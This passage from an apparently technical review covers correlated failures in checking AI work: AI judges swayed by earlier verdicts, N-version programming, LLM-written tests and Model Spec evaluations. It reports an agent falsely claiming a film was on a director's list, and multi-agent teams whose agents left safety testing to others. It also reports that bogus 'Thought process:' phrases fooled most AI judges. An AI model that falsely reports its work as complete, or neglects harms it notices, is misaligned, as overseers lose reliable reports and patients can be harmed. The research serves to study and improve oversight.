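| Guidelines drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second check that overturns unsupported failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best and added almost no overhead, though Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. They object that it also makes the judge ignore notes that are correct. But it still clearly improves accuracy here. If Sonnet is right about 75 of 100 items and receives a contrary note on every one, then without the warning it abandons about 13 correct verdicts and fixes about 8 wrong ones. With the warning, it abandons about 4 and fixes about 3.

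The lost corrections also matter less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues found that in 29% of corrections, across all four judges, the judge simply deferred to a note that happened to be true. Such a correction makes the judge more accurate but gives the developer no new information. In another 38%, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had. The remaining 33% are a real loss, because the note had led the judge to make a useful check. In one case, an agent falsely claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, and the website blocked the judge from seeing the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was true. After a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film was not on it.

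Kapetanovic and colleagues had less success with numerical scores. On one summarisation task, GPT-4.1 graded 0.43 points lower when the prompt included an earlier score. The drop was 0.63 points when they told the model to reason step by step, and 0.46 when they told it to disregard earlier scores, so neither instruction reduced the total effect. Telling the model to disregard earlier scores did stop its grade from rising and falling with them. A developer who tested only whether a higher earlier score produced a higher grade could therefore wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked.

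On the marketing messages, the same warning did help. A false label had lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages from 76% to 68%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the label was shown. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly reduce this loss of accuracy. A warning that works for one task may fail on another, even with the same model, so a developer has to test it on the task in question.

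### When a judge ought to defer

An AI judge that follows an expert may be acting sensibly on what it knows. If an expert is right 95% of the time and the judge 76%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the expert is about six times as likely to be right when they disagree. The notes in Brown and colleagues' experiment always contradicted the judge's own verdict, so for Opus they were wrong about three times in four, but nothing in the prompt revealed this. Random scores contain no information about the right verdict. These designs isolate the influence of an earlier verdict, but they cannot show how often following a genuine one would mislead a judge.

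The expert's general reliability is a weaker reason for the judge to defer when the judge has just counted all 200 records. Even when the judge is right to defer, the criminalist's paradox applies, because the judge's verdict no longer corroborates the expert's.

The closest forensic parallel is the experiment in which fingerprint experts re-examined pairs of prints from their own past cases, some with misleading details attached. Both experiments compare each checker with itself, but how often the checkers changed their verdicts is not comparable, because the AI judges read a flat contradiction of their verdict and the experts read details such as a report of a confession. Sonnet also followed verdicts attributed to an expert more than those attributed to an AI judge, much as firearms examiners seem to defer to senior colleagues.

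An earlier verdict's influence is easier to remove from an AI judge than from a human examiner, who cannot forget it. A developer can delete the verdict from the prompt and run the same model again, and the model will have no memory of it. Blind verification therefore takes one more run instead of a second expert's time. Kapetanovic and colleagues accordingly recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt.

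Guerra and colleagues suggest that the judge rate the answer before seeing the context, then see the context and report whether it changes the rating. If the developer keeps both ratings, the first can count as separate evidence, and the second can still draw on a lead like the one that sent the judge to the archived list.

Rerunning the judge without the earlier verdict removes only what the developer thinks to delete. The agent's own record may still contain a confident claim that the work is finished, and tests whose writer had already seen the code can contain the same assumption in a less visible form. Deleting the verdict also doesn't prevent mistakes that both models would make anyway, like those GPT-4.1 repeated without seeing the earlier labels.

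### Agents that leave the checking to others

Even when no false verdict spreads, checks can also fail because each checker expects someone else to look. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in teams of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

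The team's manager divided the job among eight coders, who could not talk to one another. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less with two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Coders tested their own parts, but often no agent ran the whole program on real patient data. When an agent in a group noticed that the program missed patients, it was less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone. Across five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points. The gap shrank to 4 points when comparing runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the program,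 found harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap.

That percentage should be treated with some caution. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned agents to work alone or in teams, but they did not assign the behaviours, which may partly reflect other differences between runs. They also had an AI judge identify the behaviours from the agents' records after telling it how well each program had performed. The judge had to support every finding with a quotation, which reduces the risk of bias, but being told that a program had failed could still have influenced its findings. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of a smaller gap.

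Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. This is a problem for defence in depth, because the team could still produce an unsafe program even though every coder's work went through an extra check.

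In the best remedy, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change anyone's code, and wrote a safety document for the whole team before dividing up the work. Together, these changes brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and usually close to it on the news task. A similar combination worked best for teams writing consulting proposals, where the risk was unethical advice.

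The two changes seem to work differently. A safety lead made it more likely that someone tested the whole program and fixed the problems they found. The document alone barely affected testing, but it appears to have made each coder more cautious. It also gave all eight coders the same account of what safety required, so a mistake in the document could have affected every part of the program.

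## Programs and tests written from one specification

Software engineers faced the problem of mistakes in a shared document decades before AI agents existed, when they began having several teams write the same program.

### N-version programming

In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The programs, called versions, run side by side on every input, and the system acts on the answer most give. If one version has a fault, the others outvote it. The idea comes from hardware, where engineers install spare components in case one fails.

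The gain should be large if versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 (p = 0.001). The vote goes wrong only when at least two fail on the same input, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million.

By the mid-1980s, engineers relied on a simpler form with two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Some advocates went further, arguing that developers could test two versions just by comparing their outputs, without working out the right answers, and that each version could be less reliable than a program running alone. One even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of this depends on two or more versions very rarely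 failing on the same input, which is called coincident failure.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

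Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when only about 127 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Attending the same university does not explain the overlap, because programs from different universities also failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, so if the failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

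Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the answer when a program rounds its numbers. Three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and other students checked for only one of these. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

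Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had misdescribed it. One reasonable concern was that students are not professional developers, but the participant with the most experience of this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. It is harder to know whether the result applies to other programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they tested.

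### Why programs written separately fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should happen. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x, so that a higher θ means a more difficult input. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the system will receive gives

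P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a typical version, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term, (E[θ])², is the product of the two failure rates, which is the rate of joint failure if the versions fail independently. Variance is never negative, so two versions fail together at least that often. They fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

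Suppose half of all versions fail on each of the most difficult 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and 100 times the prediction. Even though no programmer has copied another, failures that are independent on any given input become correlated when we average over easy and difficult ones.

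Voting would not help in this example. On a difficult input, at least two of three versions fail half the time, so the vote fails on 0.5% of all inputs, the same as a single version. If 60% of versions fail on an input, voting increases the chance of failure, because a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time.

When inputs differ less in difficulty, voting does help, but not as much as it would if versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. Reducing the failure rate below one in a billion still takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Developers cannot easily check which prediction is right. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software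 that must almost never fail.

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to programmers who all find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller later showed that two groups with different weaknesses could produce versions that fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives an example from a nuclear reactor protection project. A fault in one program sometimes made it output 1 wrongly, and a fault in another sometimes made it output 0 wrongly, so these faults could never make both programs wrong at once.

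### How far the specification was to blame

Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from the specification, which they had corrected after problems in an earlier experiment. If they were right, every programmer faced the same difficult problems, working from a specification that contained no wrong instructions.

Bishop suggests error masking as another cause. Suppose a program gives a warning if any of several conditions is true. A mistake about one condition has no effect when another is true, because the program gives the warning anyway. If all the conditions are false on only 10% of inputs, unrelated mistakes in two versions can show up only on those inputs. The versions will then fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The interceptor program combines many conditions in this way, so Bishop considers it something of a worst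 case. The tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found may therefore be unusually large.

In other experiments, the specification was clearly at fault. Bishop reviewed nine experiments and found that omissions and ambiguities in the specification were the main source of shared faults in most of the early ones. In one experiment on reactor shutdown software, researchers traced 12 of 104 faults to the specification. By the end of acceptance testing, 84 of the other 92 faults had been removed, but only two of these 12. A likely reason is that people who write tests from a faulty specification expect the same wrong behaviour as the programmers do.

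Tests can also introduce a fault. In the reactor protection project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three programs that seemed perfect. A later check found that the programs shared a fault that came from an incorrect acceptance test.

Later projects reduced these problems by sending every correction of the specification to all the teams and checking that each team had acted on it. One of these projects found no specification faults after acceptance testing. But sending out corrections works only if somebody notices the mistakes. If the specification is wrong, Bishop warns, several careful teams may achieve only "high conformity to the wrong specification".

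### The same experiment with AI coding agents

AI agents can write dozens of versions of a program for much less than it costs to hire 27 programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They used 69 combinations of these systems with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests, and Ron and colleagues ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

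The agents' programs did not fail independently either. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most individual programs were excellent, and 27 of the 48 never failed.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis only partly supports this. The most common shared fault was a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This part of the specification was difficult but not ambiguous. The specification was ambiguous for two other conditions, where it allowed two ways of measuring an angle that gave different answers after rounding.

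Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted the inputs on which at least two members failed. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting did much less to correct shared faults. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times. Voting therefore tended to remove the failures completely or leave nearly all of them, depending on whether two members had the same fault. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

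Changing the agent system or the language made little difference to how often programs failed on the same inputs. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. For language, the figures were 63% for the same language and 55% for different ones. One fault caused so many of these failures that the percentages mainly reflect how widespread it was. Choosing a good agent seems to have mattered more, since none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the initial tests ever failed.

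### Mixing models, languages and prompts

A single programming task cannot show whether variety usually helps. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems, using five languages and three kinds of prompt. One prompt asked only for a solution, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked for an unconventional approach. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest.

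They calculated how much voting would have improved reliability if failures were independent, then measured what share of that gain it actually achieved. The results for groups of three were:

| What varied | Share of the gain when all three were the same | Share when they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt barely mattered. Groups of five did no better by this measure. The best pair to mix, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no mixture was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 for reliability, compared with 0.97 for the strongest mixed pair. A developer with one excellent model and several mediocre ones may therefore do better using only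 the excellent one.

Differences in test difficulty could explain some of these joint failures, even if the models do not think alike. The calculation of what independence would achieve treats all the tests for a problem as equally difficult. If some are harder, programs will fail together more often than it predicts, as Eckhardt and Lee showed. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this effect in another analysis by examining ordinary and extreme inputs separately, and found excess joint failures in both. Difficulty also does not easily explain why three programs from one model gained less from voting than three from different models. That difference suggests that programs from one model share weaknesses specific to that model.

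Programs that failed on different inputs sometimes had the same fault. For one problem, 34 partly correct solutions showed 16 patterns of failure, most of which came from one mistake: using overall properties of a grid, such as its size, and ignoring how its values were arranged. The contest problems had clear specifications, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain these shared faults. The models may have learned similar habits from overlapping training data, but the experiment did not test this.

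### Tests written before and after the code

Developers usually check a program with tests, which an AI model can also write. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with an expected answer. If the model writes the tests after seeing the code, it may copy the program's mistakes into the expected answers.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each programming task came from one of three standard collections and had a written description, a correct solution and a set of reference tests. Each model wrote ten solutions to each task. From the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, the researchers discarded any that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task they then kept the one that failed the fewest, so the faults were hard to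 find.

The same model then wrote new tests for its own faulty program. In one condition, it saw only the task description. In others, it saw the code, with or without the description. Another condition recreated an ordinary coding session, with the faulty code already in the conversation as the model's own answer. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

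Tests the models wrote from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests they wrote after the faulty code. In the recreated coding session, the drop in detection ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. When a model already had the code, adding the description improved detection by only about 2 points. The code influenced the tests much as an earlier verdict can sway an AI judge, although nobody had told the models that the code was correct.

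Asking the models to reason step by step, check their own tests or summarise the code first did not solve the problem. With each method, the tests still detected 13 to 16 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Even a deliberately vague description produced better tests than the original description together with the code. The practical remedy is to have the model write the tests in a new session, before it sees any code.

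Claude Haiku 4.5 detected fewer faults when it saw the code and checked its own work than when it wrote tests from the description alone, even though it wrote nearly twice as many tests (7,789) and they ran no less of the program. Tests from the description often used fewer inputs that made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, yet they detected more faults. This suggests that models that saw the code often chose an input that could reveal the fault but expected the wrong answer. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected answers directly, so this explanation is an inference.

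Developers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites*, examined whether coverage indicates how well tests find real bugs. They used 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 pieces of Java code. Coverage could help compare models when the code they were given was correct, but it was unreliable when that code might already contain the bug. A test that expects the wrong answer can run every line of a faulty program and still pass.

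### What the remaining misses show

The models missed 75% of the faults even when they wrote the tests without seeing the code, so those misses had some other cause. The same model wrote both the program and the tests, so it may have misunderstood the task in the same way twice. The description it used for both may also have left something out.

A simpler explanation for many of the misses is that Konstantinou and colleagues kept faults that few of the reference tests exposed, so even an unrelated model might have missed most of them. Some of the faults may also have been occasional mistakes, since a model that got one of its ten solutions wrong could have got the others right. The experiment cannot separate these causes because no other model or person wrote tests for the same programs. If each model wrote tests for every other model's faulty programs, researchers could see whether a model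 is especially poor at finding its own mistakes.

The 25% figure also shows that a pass can be weak evidence of correctness when faults are hard to find. If correct programs always passed, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or 1.33, for tests written from the description and 1/0.86, or 1.16, for tests written after the code. Removing the influence of the code makes a pass better evidence, though still not strong. These figures apply only to the difficult faults in the experiment, and ordinary faults may be much easier to catch.

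### Evaluations built from the document that guided training

AI developers also write specifications for how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The same document can shape the feedback a model receives during training and later serve as the standard for testing it.

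*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test set of 596 prompts that OpenAI built to cover 225 parts of its Model Spec. Each prompt has a rubric, a short statement of what counts as an acceptable response. Researchers wrote the prompts and rubrics with help from models such as GPT-5. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives both the rubric and the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, the highest score of the models shown.

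This is a sensible way to measure whether a model follows the Model Spec. OpenAI also had people review every prompt and rubric. They labelled sample responses as compliant or not, then checked whether the rubrics led to the same verdicts. This check can catch a rubric that misstates the Spec. But the people were also judging compliance with the Spec, so their labels could not show whether the behaviour the Spec requires is right.

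If a specification leaves out a serious danger, training based on it may not teach the model to avoid that danger, nobody will write a prompt to test the missing rule, and the grader will have no rule to apply. The model could then pass every test based on the specification and still be unsafe. The reactor experiments make this concern reasonable, but it is still an inference. OpenAI's results do not measure how many dangers the Model Spec omits, and the company also uses separate safety tests that focus directly on harm.

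*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about contradictions and unclear wording. The researchers generated hundreds of thousands of questions that forced models to choose between two reasonable values. Three AI judges used the Model Spec to grade answers from five OpenAI models. All five failed on 0.7% of the questions where the models gave similar answers, and on 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other, so a model could break one by following another. Some questions may have been harder, which would also make joint failures more common, but that does not explain the contradictions.

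The judges often interpreted the document differently. Any two agreed on about 70% of verdicts, and overall agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance. Such disagreement can help a developer find unclear wording. An omission is harder to find because it may cause no disagreement. On some questions, the models gave very different answers and the judges accepted all of them, because the document included no way to tell better answers from worse ones.

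Software engineers have tried to check a specification by writing it more than once. Knight and Leveson describe one project that compared two independent specifications and corrected the faults this revealed before anyone wrote the program. Another project used three specifications, each in a different specification language, but one person wrote them all, so they were not truly independent. An AI developer could ask people who have not read its specification to list the behaviour they would consider dangerous, then write some of the tests from their list. If it asked a model to reword the existing rules instead, the new prompts would still miss the dangers those rules leave out.

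## A panel of nine AI judges

A developer who does not trust a single AI judge can ask several and accept the majority verdict. Panels of models cost far less than panels of people, and one might expect models from different companies to make different mistakes. Guneet Kohli of Apple tested that expectation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

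The case for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of jurors choose between two answers, each juror is right with probability p, and their votes are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three jurors, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. If p is below one half, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

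Nine jurors who always vote alike, however, are still right only 70% of the time.

### The judges and the questions

Kohli took the questions from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled each item. In the main set, each item consists of two sentences, and the judge decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People can disagree about, for example, whether a man playing a guitar on a stage must be performing for an audience. Kohli drew 1,000 items, split equally between those with low, moderate and high human disagreement, and treated the most popular human label as correct.

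The nine judges, from seven model families, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged every item separately, with the same prompt. Their individual accuracy ranged from 64% to 72%.

### The effective number of votes

Kohli gave each judge a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, then calculated the correlation between these scores for all 36 pairs of judges. A correlation of 1 would mean two judges got exactly the same items wrong. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391.

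This average shows how many independent judges the panel is worth. If each judge's record has variance σ², the average of n independent records has variance σ²/n. When k judges have an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average is larger, because each record tends to rise and fall with the other k − 1:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The effective number of votes is the n that makes the two variances equal:

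n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6, so a hundred judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent votes. The first five judges are equivalent to 1.96 votes on average, and the other four add 0.22.

### How often the panel was wrong

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on a task where judges choose the likelier of two explanations, and on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two AI answers.

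| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better AI answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel barely beat its best member on the main set and did worse than that member on the other sets. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. About half of these errors came from calling a pair contradictory when it was not, although only 16.5% of all the pairs were contradictory.

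The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, or 91%. If they had been independent, only about one in 5,000 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Unanimity is still evidence that a verdict is right, with a likelihood ratio of about 4, because it occurred in 40% of the panel's correct verdicts and 10% of its wrong ones.

Using judges from more companies did little to reduce the overlap. Pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93.

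Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the judges' answers more random left the number between 2.15 and 2.18. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. These results rule out one unlucky wording as the cause, but they do not show what would happen if each judge had a different prompt, because all nine received the same prompt in each test.

### Separating difficulty from other causes

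Some overlap is unavoidable because hard items mislead everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. Kohli therefore allowed for difficulty when predicting how independent judges would perform, sorting the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed and measuring each judge's pattern of errors within each group. Kohli then simulated nine judges with those patterns voting independently, 10,000 times per item. The simulated judges also did worse on disputed items, but their majority was right about 94% of the time.

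Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 7% of the 22-point gap between the prediction and the real panel. Sorting the items into ten groups raises the estimate to 13.5%, and to about a third on one of the other datasets. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which kept each judge's error rate in each group but broke any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

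Both tests measure difficulty by how much people disagree. If people find an item easy but language models find it hard, the models' joint errors on it count as dependence, even if nothing else links them. The judges may therefore just struggle with the same kinds of question, rather than having learned the same false beliefs. The difference matters little to a developer who relies on the panel, because the judges will miss the fault either way, but it matters more to someone looking for the cause.

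### The comparison with people

To simulate a human panel, Kohli drew ten of the 100 human labels at random for each item. Ten people were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on the main set and between 4.0 and 4.8 on the two other ChaosNLI sets, roughly twice as many as the nine models. Differences in item difficulty alone therefore need not reduce a panel to two votes.

But the comparison favours people. The draw effectively picks new people for every item, which hides any habits that ten fixed panellists would share across items. The correct answer was also whatever most of the 100 people had chosen, so their majority could never be marked wrong, even when it was mistaken, while the models could all be marked wrong together.

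The majority label is also a doubtful standard for disputed items. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, no label had the support of half the people. On average across all 51, about 35% of people chose the panel's answer. Many of these verdicts are defensible readings of an unclear sentence, so 72% probably understates how good the judges are. For such items, knowing that opinion is divided would be more useful than having a single label.

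The evidence of overlap is stronger. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. RewardBench answers are fixed rather than decided by a vote among 100 people, and the panel was worth even fewer votes there than on the disputed sentences.

### When a panel still helps

Pat Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli replies that they compared panels with the average judge, not the best one. The two findings are compatible. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, and their panel beat that average by 4.5 percentage points but beat the best judge by only 0.2. A developer without an answer key cannot tell which judge is best, and the best judge on one of Kohli's datasets was not the best on another. A panel is therefore a reasonable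 way to avoid relying on a poor judge, even if it is worth far less than nine independent opinions.

Sometimes a panel with few effective votes also beats its best member. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges checked product details for Amazon, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The judges were seven models with three prompts each. By Kohli's formula, this panel has 2.6 effective votes, yet its majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap on average, not how often most of the judges are wrong at once.

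However, the scoring favoured the panel. On 89% of the products, the majority agreed with a computer-generated label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label as correct without a human check. If the majority was wrong on one of these, it still counted as right, and any judge that correctly disagreed counted as wrong. An expert's review of 400 such cases suggests that about 2% of all products were mis-scored in this way. The best judge would have to be right on roughly three-quarters of those to match the panel, so the panel's lead is probably real but smaller than it looks. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the review, but the error rate for such verdicts could still be as high as about 3%.

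Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Panels of three different models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, and panels of one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

### Better ways to combine the votes

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, which seems wasteful if some are near copies of others. Kohli tried several alternatives. One infers each judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the rest, and another weights judges by their accuracy on other items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the independent prediction on any dataset. A third method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse at choosing explanations. No weighting could have helped on the 51 items where all nine judges were wrong.

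*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the shared error. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and hidden influences that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It infers these influences from how the judges' scores rise and fall together, without an answer key. In tests on 12 public datasets, it usually beat averaging and voting, and it reduced error by up to 26.8%. It also accepted fewer bogus answers that used certain phrases. With "Thought process:", a majority of judges accepted 67% of bogus answers, while CARE accepted none. With "Step by step", the figures were 57% and 39%.

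CARE normally treats the strongest influence the judges share as the quality of the answer, so if they agree mainly because they make the same mistake, it can treat that mistake as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings, which are evidence from outside the panel, when this seems likely. Kohli expects such methods to face the same limit as the others but did not test CARE on the nine judges. CARE's successes therefore show that a panel can sometimes correct a shared bias, but not that CARE would have closed much of Kohli's gap.

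### Checking judges by logic alone

Disagreement between judges can show that at least one is faulty, even when nobody knows the right answers. If two judges give different verdicts on 30% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 30%. At least one of them is therefore wrong on 15% or more and fails a 90% accuracy requirement, however correlated their errors are. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalizes this idea into a test of whether any possible answer key would let all the judges meet a required standard.

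The paper's worked example appears to contain a mistake. GPT-4 and a group of human graders each compared 25 pairs of answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they cannot both have been right more than half the time on each of the three verdicts. But if the human graders were always right, GPT-4 would have been right on 3 of 4, 10 of 18 and 3 of 3 pairs, which is more than half for each verdict.

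The principle is sound, but disagreement does not show which judge is wrong, and a test based on disagreement misses mistakes that all the judges share. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same wrong label on 29 items, and those are the errors a developer most needs to find.

### A different kind of judge

A judge that works differently might make different mistakes. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using a decision model, which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared TypeSafe's Jev with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that were newer than most of Kohli's. They later added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. All the judges graded work that people had already rated, including essays and chatbot replies.

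Rao and Callison-Burch examined the decision model's 12 most confident wrong grades in each of seven sets of graded work. The language models gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these items, and the same as the Decider in 86.5%. About half would have matched if the errors had been independent. This estimate allows for a general tendency to grade harshly, because it is based on how often each language model gives the same wrong grade to other work that deserves the same mark. The overlap was smaller across all of Jev's errors, where the match rate was 9 to 34 percentage points higher than independent errors would produce.

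This limits what a developer can gain by letting Jev grade everything and sending only its uncertain cases to a language model. Doing so cut costs, but it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the cut-off that worked best on the test data. Jev's confident errors stayed in the results, and the language model would seldom have corrected them anyway.

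Rao and Callison-Burch list several possible causes:

- The judges may all read the grading criteria too literally.
- The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out.
- The models may have acquired the same assumptions in training.
- The models may be reluctant to give top grades.
- The raters themselves disagreed about some of the work.

They write that their data "cannot tell them apart". The two kinds of judge may also be more alike than they seem. Perplexity built the Decider from a Qwen language model and trained it partly on labels from an OpenAI model closely related to one of the judges in the comparison. TypeSafe does not disclose what it trained Jev on.

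### Is shared pretraining the cause?

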